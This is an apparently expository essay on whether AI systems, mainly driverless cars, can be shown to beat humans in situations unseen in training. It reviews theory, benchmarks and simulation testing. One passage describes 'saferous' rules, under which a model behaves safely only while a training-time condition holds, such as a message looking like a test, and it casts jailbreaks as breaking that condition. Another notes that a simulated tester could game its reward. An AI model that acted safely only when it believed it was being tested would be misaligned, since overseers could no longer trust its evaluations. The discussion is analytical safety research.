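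Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so two rules fit the training set equally well: copy the number, or copy every digit except the last and write 0 at the end. People choose the first rule, but the networks behaved as if they had learned the second. Marcus contrasts such failures with an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules from a few examples in two minutes.

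Marcus concluded that networks could interpolate between their training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. As a more open-ended problem, he gave the example of how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." His argument was reasonable at the time but is a poor guide to current systems, because he was mostly describing networks trained for a single task. He also asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Today's chatbots answer this one easily, though his essay is presumably in their training data. He was also criticizing deep learning, not machines in general, and wanted to keep it as one tool among many.

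Yuille and Liu treat human vision's ability to cope with the combinatorial explosion as a clue to how machines could do it. People manage with a billion images a year, which is evidence that finite training can be enough for a suitable learner, even if the networks of 2018 had not overcome the problem. They suspect that part of the answer is compositionality, which means learning a limited number of parts and the rules for combining them. Someone who has learned these can interpret combinations they have never seen.

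The fourth premise also conflicts with the conclusion it is meant to support. It is a claim about how people and machines compare in cases nobody has observed. If no test could show that machines do better in such cases, none could show that people do. A sceptic can avoid this conflict only by supporting the premise with something other than test results, such as a theory of how brains differ from computers.

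### Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical limit

Landgrebe and Smith offer a theory of this kind. In simplified form, their argument is:

- The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning roughly the brain and nervous system.
- To write this software, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
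- The human neurocognitive system is a complex system, and it is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
- Therefore, a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible.

In this argument, a complex system is one that evolves, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which restates the argument, contrasts complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. It also stresses that the argument concerns the availability of models, so faster computers would not help. The second edition of the book, published in 2025, retains the argument.

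Formally, the argument rests on the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. Roughly, a system is ergodic if a long enough record of it shows how often each of its possible states occurs. Repeated throws of a die are ergodic, but city traffic is not, because a century of records that begins with horse carts is little help in predicting how many electric scooters there will be next year. This part of the argument bears most directly on verification, since a test score is an average over past cases. But a human baseline is also such an average, so the difficulty affects both sides of the comparison.

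In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the second claim. They compare it to the halting problem, where mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport objects that they give no such proof. They review existing methods and appeal to physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who concluded that the necessary advance would never come.

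Landgrebe and Smith's reply to Rapaport weakens their position further. In their book, they say that a mathematical impossibility holds for a priori reasons, not because of any shortcoming in human brains. But in the reply they trace the limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they consider almost certainly biological. That is a shortcoming of human brains, and it leaves open whether some other method could succeed.

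Rapaport also argues that a machine would not need a perfect model, because people themselves act on partial models of the world. He doubts that emulating the brain is the only route, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly without understanding feathers. He suggests combining neural networks with programs that reason using explicit symbols, citing Marcus's writing from 2023 among other sources. Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument relies on perfection. They say nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt.

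Landgrebe and Smith's own analogy suggests that partial models can be good enough. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they write that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. The weather is a complex system and forecasts are often wrong, but meteorologists can check every day whether a computer forecast does better than a person who looks at the sky. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, similarly notes that flawed computer models are arguably the best tools we have for dealing with hurricanes. Machines can use these flawed approximations just as people do, so if using them counts as coping with a hurricane for people, it counts for machines too.

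Landgrebe and Smith, replying to a similar argument by Simon, say that the reasoning he criticises is not theirs. They add that human intelligence is universal, because people can apply it to any subject at any time. Even if that is true, it does not show that people make fewer mistakes than a machine on any particular set of new cases.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from producing another of the same type. A model that cannot predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land may still generate realistic hurricanes, and a machine with human-level intelligence need not copy any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer does not become a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. But a comparison of performance depends only on the output. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo is more capable than people at Go, while denying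 that it is more intelligent. Similarly, an unintelligent machine might cause fewer crashes than human drivers do, and their argument, even if sound, would not rule this out.

### No guarantee or no evidence

The first three premises imply that training alone gives no guarantee about cases outside the training set, and the fourth adds nothing to this conclusion. So in an open-ended situation, no training record, however good, can establish that a system outperforms humans in every case.

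The stronger conclusion, that no evidence of superiority is possible, needs the further premise that only a guarantee counts as evidence. Landgrebe and Smith come close to asserting this premise for self-driving cars when they ask for the sort of reliability "that can be provided by mathematical proof". Rapaport quotes the passage and replies that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if they have some kinds of accident that people don't. He is asking for average superiority, which testers can measure on cases they can sample.

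The stronger conclusion also does not account for the difference between training and testing. In the braking example, a tester can wet the road and put a box in the lane, then repeat the test with a cloud of steam. If the car brakes for the box and drives through the steam, the tester knows that it follows the first of the four rules. With 50 features nobody can try every case, but a sample is still informative. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a machine fails in 2% or in 20% of unfamiliar cases, and the machine then handles 30 randomly chosen unfamiliar cases without a failure. The 2% rate is now about 440 times as likely as the 20% rate.

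The next unfamiliar case may be completely different from the 30 tested, especially since those were limited to cases the tester could find. The result therefore doesn't justify claiming a 2% failure rate for every future surprise. But it is worthless only if the 30 cases give no information about the next one. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on that assumption, and anyone who accepts it has no reason to trust a human driver either.

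## Why learned systems can succeed beyond their training data

A system can handle a case it has never encountered if it has learned a rule that holds there. For example, a pupil who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers that appear in no textbook. Many rules fit any finite training set, so success on new cases depends on which one the system learns. Which rule it learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, a built-in preference among rules that fit the training set equally well.

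Some of this preference comes from how engineers connect the parts of a network. Marcus's small networks, which learned to copy even binary numbers but failed on odd ones, had separate parameters for each output digit. The last digit was always 0 in training, so its parameters never had to produce anything else. A network with the same parameters for every digit would have learned to copy from the other positions and done the same for the last digit. But an inductive bias helps only if it suits the task. If the task had been to round every number down to an even one, the network with separate parameters would have given the right answers, and the one with shared parameters would have failed on odd numbers.

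### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose that learners should generally prefer sparse rules, which depend on only a few of the available features. They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald found so far fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds are grue", but from 2030 the first rule predicts green emeralds and the second predicts blue ones. The "green" rule depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while the "grue" rule also depends on the date, so a learner that prefers sparse rules chooses "green".

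The same preference selects the sensible rule in the previous section's braking example. "Brake for solid objects in the lane" uses two facts, while the other three rules also depend on whether the road is wet. No other rule that uses two facts or fewer fits all six training cases.

Aaronson and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose each case has n features and the correct rule f uses at most k of them. The learner looks for a rule h that also uses at most k features and fits every training example. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. If the training set has at least

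m = C × (V + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h errs on at most a share ε of later cases. The condition is that the features in A occur in the same combinations, and equally often, in training and in use. All other features may change in any way at all. C is a constant, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of cases that rules on k given features can label in every possible way. The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is low. Going from 50 features to a million multiplies it by only about 3.5.

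If the features in A become more or less common, the number of examples has to grow by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, as in the theorem in the first section, but ρ now depends only on A. In the braking example, the training set contains no objects in the lane on a wet road. If all eight cases are equally common in use, ρ over all three facts is zero and there is no guarantee. The rarest combinations of the two facts that matter each make up a sixth of the training set and a quarter of the cases in use. ρ over these two facts is therefore 2/3, so the shift requires only about 50% more examples.

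A has to include the features of both the learned rule and the correct one, because the learned rule may use something that never varied in training. In the example of the cats, dogs and red pixel, the correct rule uses one feature. If k is 2, a rule that gives the correct answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers otherwise also qualifies, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it when the pixel is yellow. Setting k to 1 excludes that rule. The protection therefore comes from a tight limit on k, and nobody can determine the right limit from the training set.

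The theorem covers novelty that does not change the right answer. For example, a car that brakes for solid objects in its lane can drive past a mural unlike any in its training images. The theorem does not cover the trailer loaded with traffic lights, because what the car should do depends both on whether a lamp is a traffic light and on whether it is being carried by a vehicle, and that combination never occurred in training.

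Camera images are harder to handle, because no small set of pixels shows whether a child is in the road. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of all the inputs, like those computed by the first layer of a neural network. For the broad class of such rules that they analyse, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than to its logarithm, which is much faster.

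They also tried sparsity on US census data from 2024. They trained simple models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texans. They penalized the size of the coefficients, which pushed many of them to zero, and varied the penalty to get models that used between 8 and about 700 columns of data. The accuracies below give equal weight to the groups above and below $50,000.

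| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest models perform as well as any in California but much worse in Texas. Part of the drop may come from how the experiment handled categories that occur only in California, since their columns were zero for every Texan. The practical benefit of sparsity is also smaller than the last row suggests. A developer who had only the Californian data would have picked about 449 columns, because that number did best on held-out Californians, and would have lost only 0.6 points in Texas compared with the best choice there. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association because they compared columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns combinations of columns.

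### Preferring short programs

Goodman anticipated the reply that "green" is simpler than "grue". People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until 2030, green afterwards) as their basic words would find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards". Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. That assumption is reasonable for a car, whose engineers chose its sensors, but it does not explain why the correct rules should depend on only a few of those features.

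*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that makes the choice of rule look even more arbitrary. A function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and a learner knows that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The obvious rule that fits these examples leaves every number unchanged, so 0 stays 0. Another rule that fits them is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9. Statistical theory recommends choosing from a small family of rules, because a rule that fits the data is then less likely to fit by luck. That advice can't decide between these two rules, because the first belongs to a family of 361 straight lines and the second to an equally small family, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Choosing a family because it has succeeded in the past would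 itself rely on induction, which would also need to be justified.

Their solution is to prefer rules that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them from what the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can retrieve it with one short command. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything the learner can draw on. For a new AI system this might include the whole web and any software on it, while for an animal it includes whatever evolution has built in.

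The ideal form of this preference is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The predictor runs every possible program and averages their predictions, giving a program of b bits a weight of about 2^−b. Its loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to each thing that then happened. Let M(x) be the probability that the average gives to a whole sequence x, and ν(x) the probability that one particular program gives to it. The average contains that program with weight 2^−b, so

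M(x) ≥ 2^−b ν(x), and therefore loss of M ≤ loss of ν + b

A program of 100 bits can beat the average by at most 100 bits in total. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a stronger version for a learner with a given vantage point. Apart from a small constant, another program can beat the learner by no more than the information about the data that the program's code contains and the learner lacks.

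This guarantee explains how finite experience can be enough, but it is of limited use for verification because it compares the learner with its rivals and does not give an error rate. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that nobody can be sure the predictions will be accurate. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute. Its bound applies to total loss, so all of its excess loss over a rival could come from a single surprise. After a long enough run of identical outcomes, the ideal predictor is almost certain of another, and the guarantee does not stop it from being wrong at the first exception. The bound fails if we count mistakes instead of this loss. For any prediction strategy, there is a sequence on which it gets every step wrong, while some rival that always gives the same answer is right at least half the time.

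The idea helps to interpret cases where people outperform a machine. Some image classifiers identify water birds by the water behind them. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether the ideal predictor would make the same mistake with the same data. If it would, a better learning algorithm won't help, and engineers should find out what people know about birds that is missing from the training data.

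It is still uncertain whether real networks have anything like this preference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about large networks with randomly chosen parameters. It shows that a disproportionate share of parameter settings produce functions that a much smaller network could also compute, so a random setting that fits the data is more likely to produce a simple function. But small networks are related to short programs, not the same as them, and actual training does not choose parameters at random.

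Ebtekar and colleagues also apply a version of Goodman's puzzle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but not in later use. They call a system "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Training on safe responses is equally training on saferous ones. They add that most jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get language models to ignore their safety training, amount to introducing a situation where such a condition fails. One of the four braking rules was saferous because it stopped for solid objects in the lane only when the road was dry.

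A preference for short programs makes saferous rules less likely, because describing E takes extra bits. If it takes 20 bits, the ideal predictor initially assigns the saferous rule about a million times less probability than the safe one. If E is something the system can already describe briefly, such as whether a message looks like a test, it might take 3 bits, and the saferous rule would be only 8 times less likely. The comparison also assumes that the safe rule is the shorter program, which nobody has shown for a real system.

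### Training on a wide range of tasks

Developers can also influence which rule a system learns by varying what they train it on. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures how much variety this takes in a very simple setting. It studies in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A model learns in context when it works out a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

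Each task was a hidden list of ten weights, w. The model received up to 50 examples, each with ten random numbers x and their weighted sum y = w·x, and had to predict the last y. Because every w had length 1, the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues chose one point on the sphere as the pole and trained twelve models, each only on tasks within an angle φ of that pole, with φ ranging from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). They then tested each model on tasks in narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

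Models trained with φ below about 120° did well on new tasks inside their training range and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. The threshold rose to about 135° when the examples contained random errors or when the model had to give a yes-or-no answer. Changing the number of layers or dimensions did not affect it.

A threshold of 120° is two thirds of the range of angles, but in ten dimensions a cap of that size covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a cap of 135° covers over 99%. Measured by surface area, the models had to be trained on nearly all the tasks before they could do the rest. In three dimensions the threshold was still near 120°, but the cap covers only 75%. Some ability carried over well below the threshold. Models trained on a 45° cap, less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions, did better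 near the opposite pole than they would have by choosing the nearest task in their training range.

A statistically optimal predictor that took the training range as given would treat every task outside it as impossible, so the best it could do would be to choose the nearest task within the range. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers succeeded outside the range because they had failed to fit the optimal solution inside it. However, the narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks within their range when the input contained few examples.

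Variety helped only when there were enough separate training tasks. In a further 480 models, the researchers varied both φ and the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks, models learned those tasks and did badly on all others. With more tasks but a small φ, they handled new tasks only within the training range.

Goddard and colleagues also list shifts where other researchers found that transformers fail, such as a change in the kind of relationship between x and y, or test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. The larger obstacle to applying the result is that they could measure φ only because they had constructed the whole sphere. Nobody knows what share of possible traffic situations a training set covers, so a driverless-car developer can't tell whether a system is past its threshold.

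### A bound on error in new conditions

Engineers would ideally calculate the error rate in new conditions from things they can measure beforehand. The best-known attempt is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

Here ½d measures the distance between the two distributions. Any two rules from the family that the learner chooses from disagree at some rate on old data and at some rate on new data, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled images because it doesn't require correct answers. The term λ is the lowest sum of error on old data and error on new data that any single rule in the family achieves.

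To prove the bound, let h be the learned rule and g the rule that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new data at most ½d more often than on old data, and on old data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So the error of h on new data is at most its error on old data, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of g's errors on old and new data.

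Suppose a detector errs on 2% of old cases, ½d is 5% and λ is 1%. Its error in the new conditions is then at most 8%. If people err on 10% of the new cases, this would verify that the detector is more accurate than they are on average in those conditions. In practice, both ½d and λ cause problems.

The distance is often so large that the bound is useless. In the red pixel example, the pixel is red in training and yellow afterwards. The sensible rule and the one that reverses its answers when the pixel is yellow agree throughout training but always disagree afterwards, so ½d is 100%, although nobody expects a real network to fail. Aaronson and colleagues say the condition for a useful bound is "virtually never" satisfied in the cases people care about.

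Nobody can calculate λ without correct answers for new cases. Suppose a new regulation reclassifies minibuses, which make up 10% of the vehicles on the road, and nothing else changes. The images look the same, so ½d is zero, and a detector that was perfect under the old regulation still makes no errors on old data. But every rule is now wrong about minibuses under one regulation or the other, so λ is 10%, which nobody could discover from the images alone.

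Sparsity helps with the distance because irrelevant changes no longer matter, but someone still has to assume a value for λ. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to data that no rule fits perfectly and obtain an error of at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest achievable error on the training distribution and r is a lower limit on ρ for the relevant features. If opt is 1%, λ is 2% and r is ½, the bound is 6% plus ε.

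### Predicting accuracy from other measurements

Researchers have looked for regularities in how models perform on new kinds of data, rather than guarantees. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) tested many models on data like their training data and again on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on rescaled axes, the models fell close to a straight line for a range of shifts, including new versions of standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but by an amount that the line predicted. An engineer could therefore fit the line to existing models and use it to estimate a new model's accuracy on the shifted data.

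The line does not always exist. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial distortions and for tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues later reported real data sets on which models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in new ones. The census experiment is another exception: models using 449 and 702 columns were almost equally accurate in California but nearly nine points apart in Texas. Researchers also need correct answers for the new data, at least once, to draw the line.

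Baek and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate models' accuracy on shifted data without the correct answers. When models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to fall on nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured without knowing which model is right. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and nine others, most of which use a model's confidence or the pattern of its predictions. Each method had to rank models by their accuracy on shifted data without using the correct answers. The test covered 1,444 models and 29 data sets, 27 of them made up of images.

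Yu and colleagues compared the predicted rankings with the true ones by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. They called a method effective on a data set if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Data set | What is different in the new data | Effective methods out of 10 | Correlation for the agreement method |
|---|---|---|---|
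| CIFAR-10-C | artificial distortions such as blur | 9 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 9 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a repeat of the original data collection | 5 | 1.00 |
| iWildCam | locations of wildlife cameras | 0 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals that supplied the tissue images | 2 | −0.64 |
| CelebA | only blond men | 0 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | only women who are ill | 1 | −0.53 |

The agreement method worked on 20 of the 29 data sets, a good result for such a simple method. But every method failed on many data sets, and some failures were worse than guessing. On Camelyon17, the models that the agreement method ranked highest tended to be the least accurate.

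Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods did well on NICO++ because new backgrounds mostly change the images and not the right answers. They suspect overconfidence in the cases of CelebA and CheXpert. Most blond people in the CelebA training images are women, so models learn to associate the two and then confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence can't detect an error of this kind. (The CelebA result is less certain than the others because it rests on 30 models and 180 test images.)

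Even a perfect ranking of models would not show that any of them outperforms people. An engineer who has pictures from the new conditions can often do better by paying people to label some of them. With 400 labelled images and an error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.5 percentage points, however much conditions have changed. The prediction methods are mainly useful where labels are expensive, as in medicine, or where conditions change too quickly for labelling to keep up.

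All ten methods need pictures from the new conditions, though the pictures can be unlabelled. No pictures of electric scooters on a city's streets existed before the first scooters appeared there.

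## Using simulation to produce rare situations

Simulation is the main practical reply to the argument that finite training cannot cover every case. If a situation doesn't occur often enough, engineers can create it in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt when the car fails. For example, a simulator could have shown electric scooters on a city's streets before anyone rode one there, if somebody had thought to include them.

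Engineers use simulated cases both to train a system and to test it, but training on a case makes it less useful for testing how the system handles new situations. A car trained on thousands of simulated elephants may cope well with the next one, but this is weak evidence about how it would handle an animal it has not been trained on. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its software masters complex scenarios in virtual worlds before encountering them on the road, and also describes simulation as a more rigorous safety benchmark. The benchmark measures how the software handles novelty only if Waymo keeps the benchmark scenes, and close variations of them, out of training.

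### Importance sampling

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million. Testers who simulate ordinary traffic would have to wait a million trials, on average, for each case. Importance sampling makes the event more common and then corrects the result:

1. The testers change the simulator so that the driver cuts in on one trip in 100.
2. They give each trial a weight, which is its true probability divided by its new one. For a trial with a cut-in, this is (1/1,000,000)/(1/100) = 1/10,000. Trials without one get a weight of about 1.01, because they are now slightly too rare.
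3. They run 10,000 trials, of which about 100 contain a cut-in. Say the car crashes in 20 of these and in none of the others.
4. They add up the weights of the crashes, which gives 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 crashes in 10,000 trials, or one crash in 5 million.

Without the change, the testers would have needed about 100 million trials to see 20 crashes. The change gave them the same precision with one ten-thousandth of the work.

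In general, if x_i is the i-th of n trials,

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ A(x_i) P(x_i)/q(x_i)

where A is 1 if the trial ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the trial in ordinary traffic and q is its probability in the altered simulator. On average, this gives the right rate for ordinary traffic, provided that q is above zero for every trial that could occur there and end in a crash.

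The method needs P, which a simulation cannot supply. If drivers actually cut in ten times per million trips, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and the 10,000 trials would not reveal the error. If the traffic model contains no elephants, their probability is zero and the estimate leaves out any crashes involving them. Importance sampling therefore handles Knight's measurable risk but not his uncertainty.

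### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this method to continuous traffic. They built a model of ordinary traffic from large collections of driving data at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns a probability to each manoeuvre that each surrounding vehicle could make, such as braking at a certain rate or changing lane.

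A trial is therefore a long series of choices, and its weight is the product of the ratios P/q for every choice. If testers altered every choice, the weights would vary so much that a handful of trials would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues leave the traffic natural except at rare dangerous moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. They trained this network only on moments when such a move could affect the risk of a crash, which in their basic experiment meant discarding 99.78% of the time steps.

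In that experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million trials in natural traffic and in 32,100 of every 10 million in hostile traffic. After weighting, the average crash in hostile traffic counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash, and the two estimates of the crash rate in natural traffic agreed within the precision of the experiment.

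Estimating the rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes, which would require about 190 million trials in natural traffic. In hostile traffic, it took 91,000 trials. The reduction is roughly 2,100-fold rather than 20,000-fold because the crashes have very different weights, and a few heavily weighted ones add a lot of uncertainty.

| Setting | Trials needed in natural traffic | Trials needed in hostile traffic | Saving |
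|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software reacted to virtual vehicles. The savings there look far larger, but Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model to keep the number of laps manageable. They also sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, so these trials tested its decisions but not its ability to detect vehicles with its own sensors.

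Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that estimates from hostile traffic match, on average, the crash rate in their model of natural traffic. This does not show that the model matches real traffic. They mainly varied vehicle movements and road shape, and left conditions such as weather to future work.

They rewarded the artificial tester for making the estimate precise, but they report that a tester can achieve this by never producing the kinds of crash that are hard to estimate. One version of their training gave too low a crash rate, which they attribute to this sort of effect. They avoided it by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy that the tester could not influence.

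The study has no human baseline for the same roads. Its simulated car crashed about 0.6 times per million miles. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of 1.9 for average American drivers, but that figure covers all kinds of roads and weather, so the two are not comparable.

A two-part proposal uses the same approach in a driving test for automated vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in its simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and takes this as confirmation that the simulator is faithful. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that a traffic model built from ordinary driving may get the rate of dangerous events wrong, because the data contain so few. The method therefore adjusts how strongly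 various human errors affect the simulated drivers until the frequencies of different crash types are close to the real ones. If the researchers used the same Michigan records for this adjustment, the close match is expected and confirms little. It would be more convincing to fit the errors to some years of records and predict the others, or to fit them to Michigan and predict Ohio.

### Replaying fatal crashes

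Engineers can also use simulation to replay particular crashes with a different driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, did this with Waymo's software as the driver. They identified all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo now operates. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who wanted the results or why, reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The study was left with 72 crashes after excluding those that had no usable records, occurred on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, or involved no vehicle that a Waymo car could sensibly replace.

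The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They called the driver whose unexpected move began the crash, such as running a red light, the initiator, and a driver who had to react to that move a responder. The software might have avoided many of these crashes just by driving at a different speed and arriving at a different moment. The researchers therefore generally timed its approach so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and then let only the software react. They ran each case five times and reported the worst outcome.

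In the role of the driver who initiated the crash, the software avoided all 52 crashes. In the role of the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 and made 4 less severe. The risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of those 4, but only from 48% to 37% in another. The other 3 crashes were unchanged, and in each of them another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The software earned its perfect score as initiator mostly by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane or waiting for a gap before turning, so the score is less impressive than it sounds. The larger problem is that people had crashed in every case selected, so the software could not crash more often than they did. Suppose human drivers crash in 100 of a million situations, and a machine avoids 95 of those crashes but has 200 others in situations that people handle easily. A replay of the human crashes would show that the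 machine prevents 95% of them, although it crashes about twice as often as people do.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out crashes the software itself might cause. They also used a single reconstruction for each crash and sensors of average quality, and mostly left out other traffic, which might have blocked the car's view. In some cases the software only narrowly avoided the crash, so a small error in the reconstruction could change the result.

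The human drivers are a weak baseline too, since some of them may have been distracted or drunk. Waymo's follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, therefore uses a model of an attentive human driver, called NIEON, in responder roles from the same set of crashes, leaving out crashes in which another vehicle hit the responder's car from behind. Until each emergency begins, NIEON drives exactly as Waymo's software would have, so the comparison measures only how well each reacts. NIEON is a much better baseline, but both drivers are simulated, and the result depends on how well NIEON represents people.

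### A simulator that learned from video

Waymo announced a more ambitious simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next in a scene, including how the scene responds to someone's actions. The Waymo model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses.

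Waymo uses simulation to generate situations that its fleet has never observed. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed, and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or change what the car does to see what would have happened. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, which Waymo considers the most realistic method because it starts from real footage.

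Waymo's announcement consists of video clips, interactive displays and a description of the system. Waymo calls the scenes "hyper-realistic" but gives no figures for their accuracy, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Viewers can judge from the clips whether the simulated elephant looks realistic, but not whether real lidar would give the same readings or whether Waymo's software would behave the same way in front of a real elephant.

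*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, warns that a video can look perfect and still be physically impossible, and that a model whose videos score well can still drift badly once a system interacts with it. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, has separate tests for image quality and for how well a simulated scene follows the car's actions.

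Google DeepMind has since released Genie 4. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in its scenes can drift over time. In a simulated drive, a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van might never reappear, and a car that failed to slow down for them would pass the test. Waymo has adapted Genie 3 for driving and may have reduced such errors, but it has not published measurements that would show this.

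### Objections and replies

The difference between a simulated drive and the same drive on a real road is called the reality gap. It can make a car fail for a reason that doesn't exist on the road, or pass because the simulator left out what would have made it fail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and that these results can also differ from reality. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) names three kinds of bias in simulations of dangerous traffic: behavioral, kinematic and distributional. Roughly, simulated drivers may do things no person would do, vehicles may move in ways no real car can, and some types of crash may be too common.

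A simulator is a finite model built from finite knowledge, but it can be right about cases that nobody has recorded. A few equations of motion give a lorry's stopping distance for any speed and load, including combinations that have never occurred. A sceptic can argue that the model's finiteness makes the gap unavoidable, and this objection is strongest where there are no such equations, for example when predicting how a frightened horse or an impatient scooter rider will react to a driverless car.

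A learned simulator also inherits the gaps in its own training data. Waymo responds that Genie 3 learned from far more varied material than the company's own driving data. This partly addresses the problem, because the simulator can fill gaps in the driving data with what it learned elsewhere. But videos of elephants rarely show them near driverless cars, and they contain no lidar readings. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, the simulator must itself generalise beyond its data to produce those readings, and the test was supposed to check this kind of generalisation.

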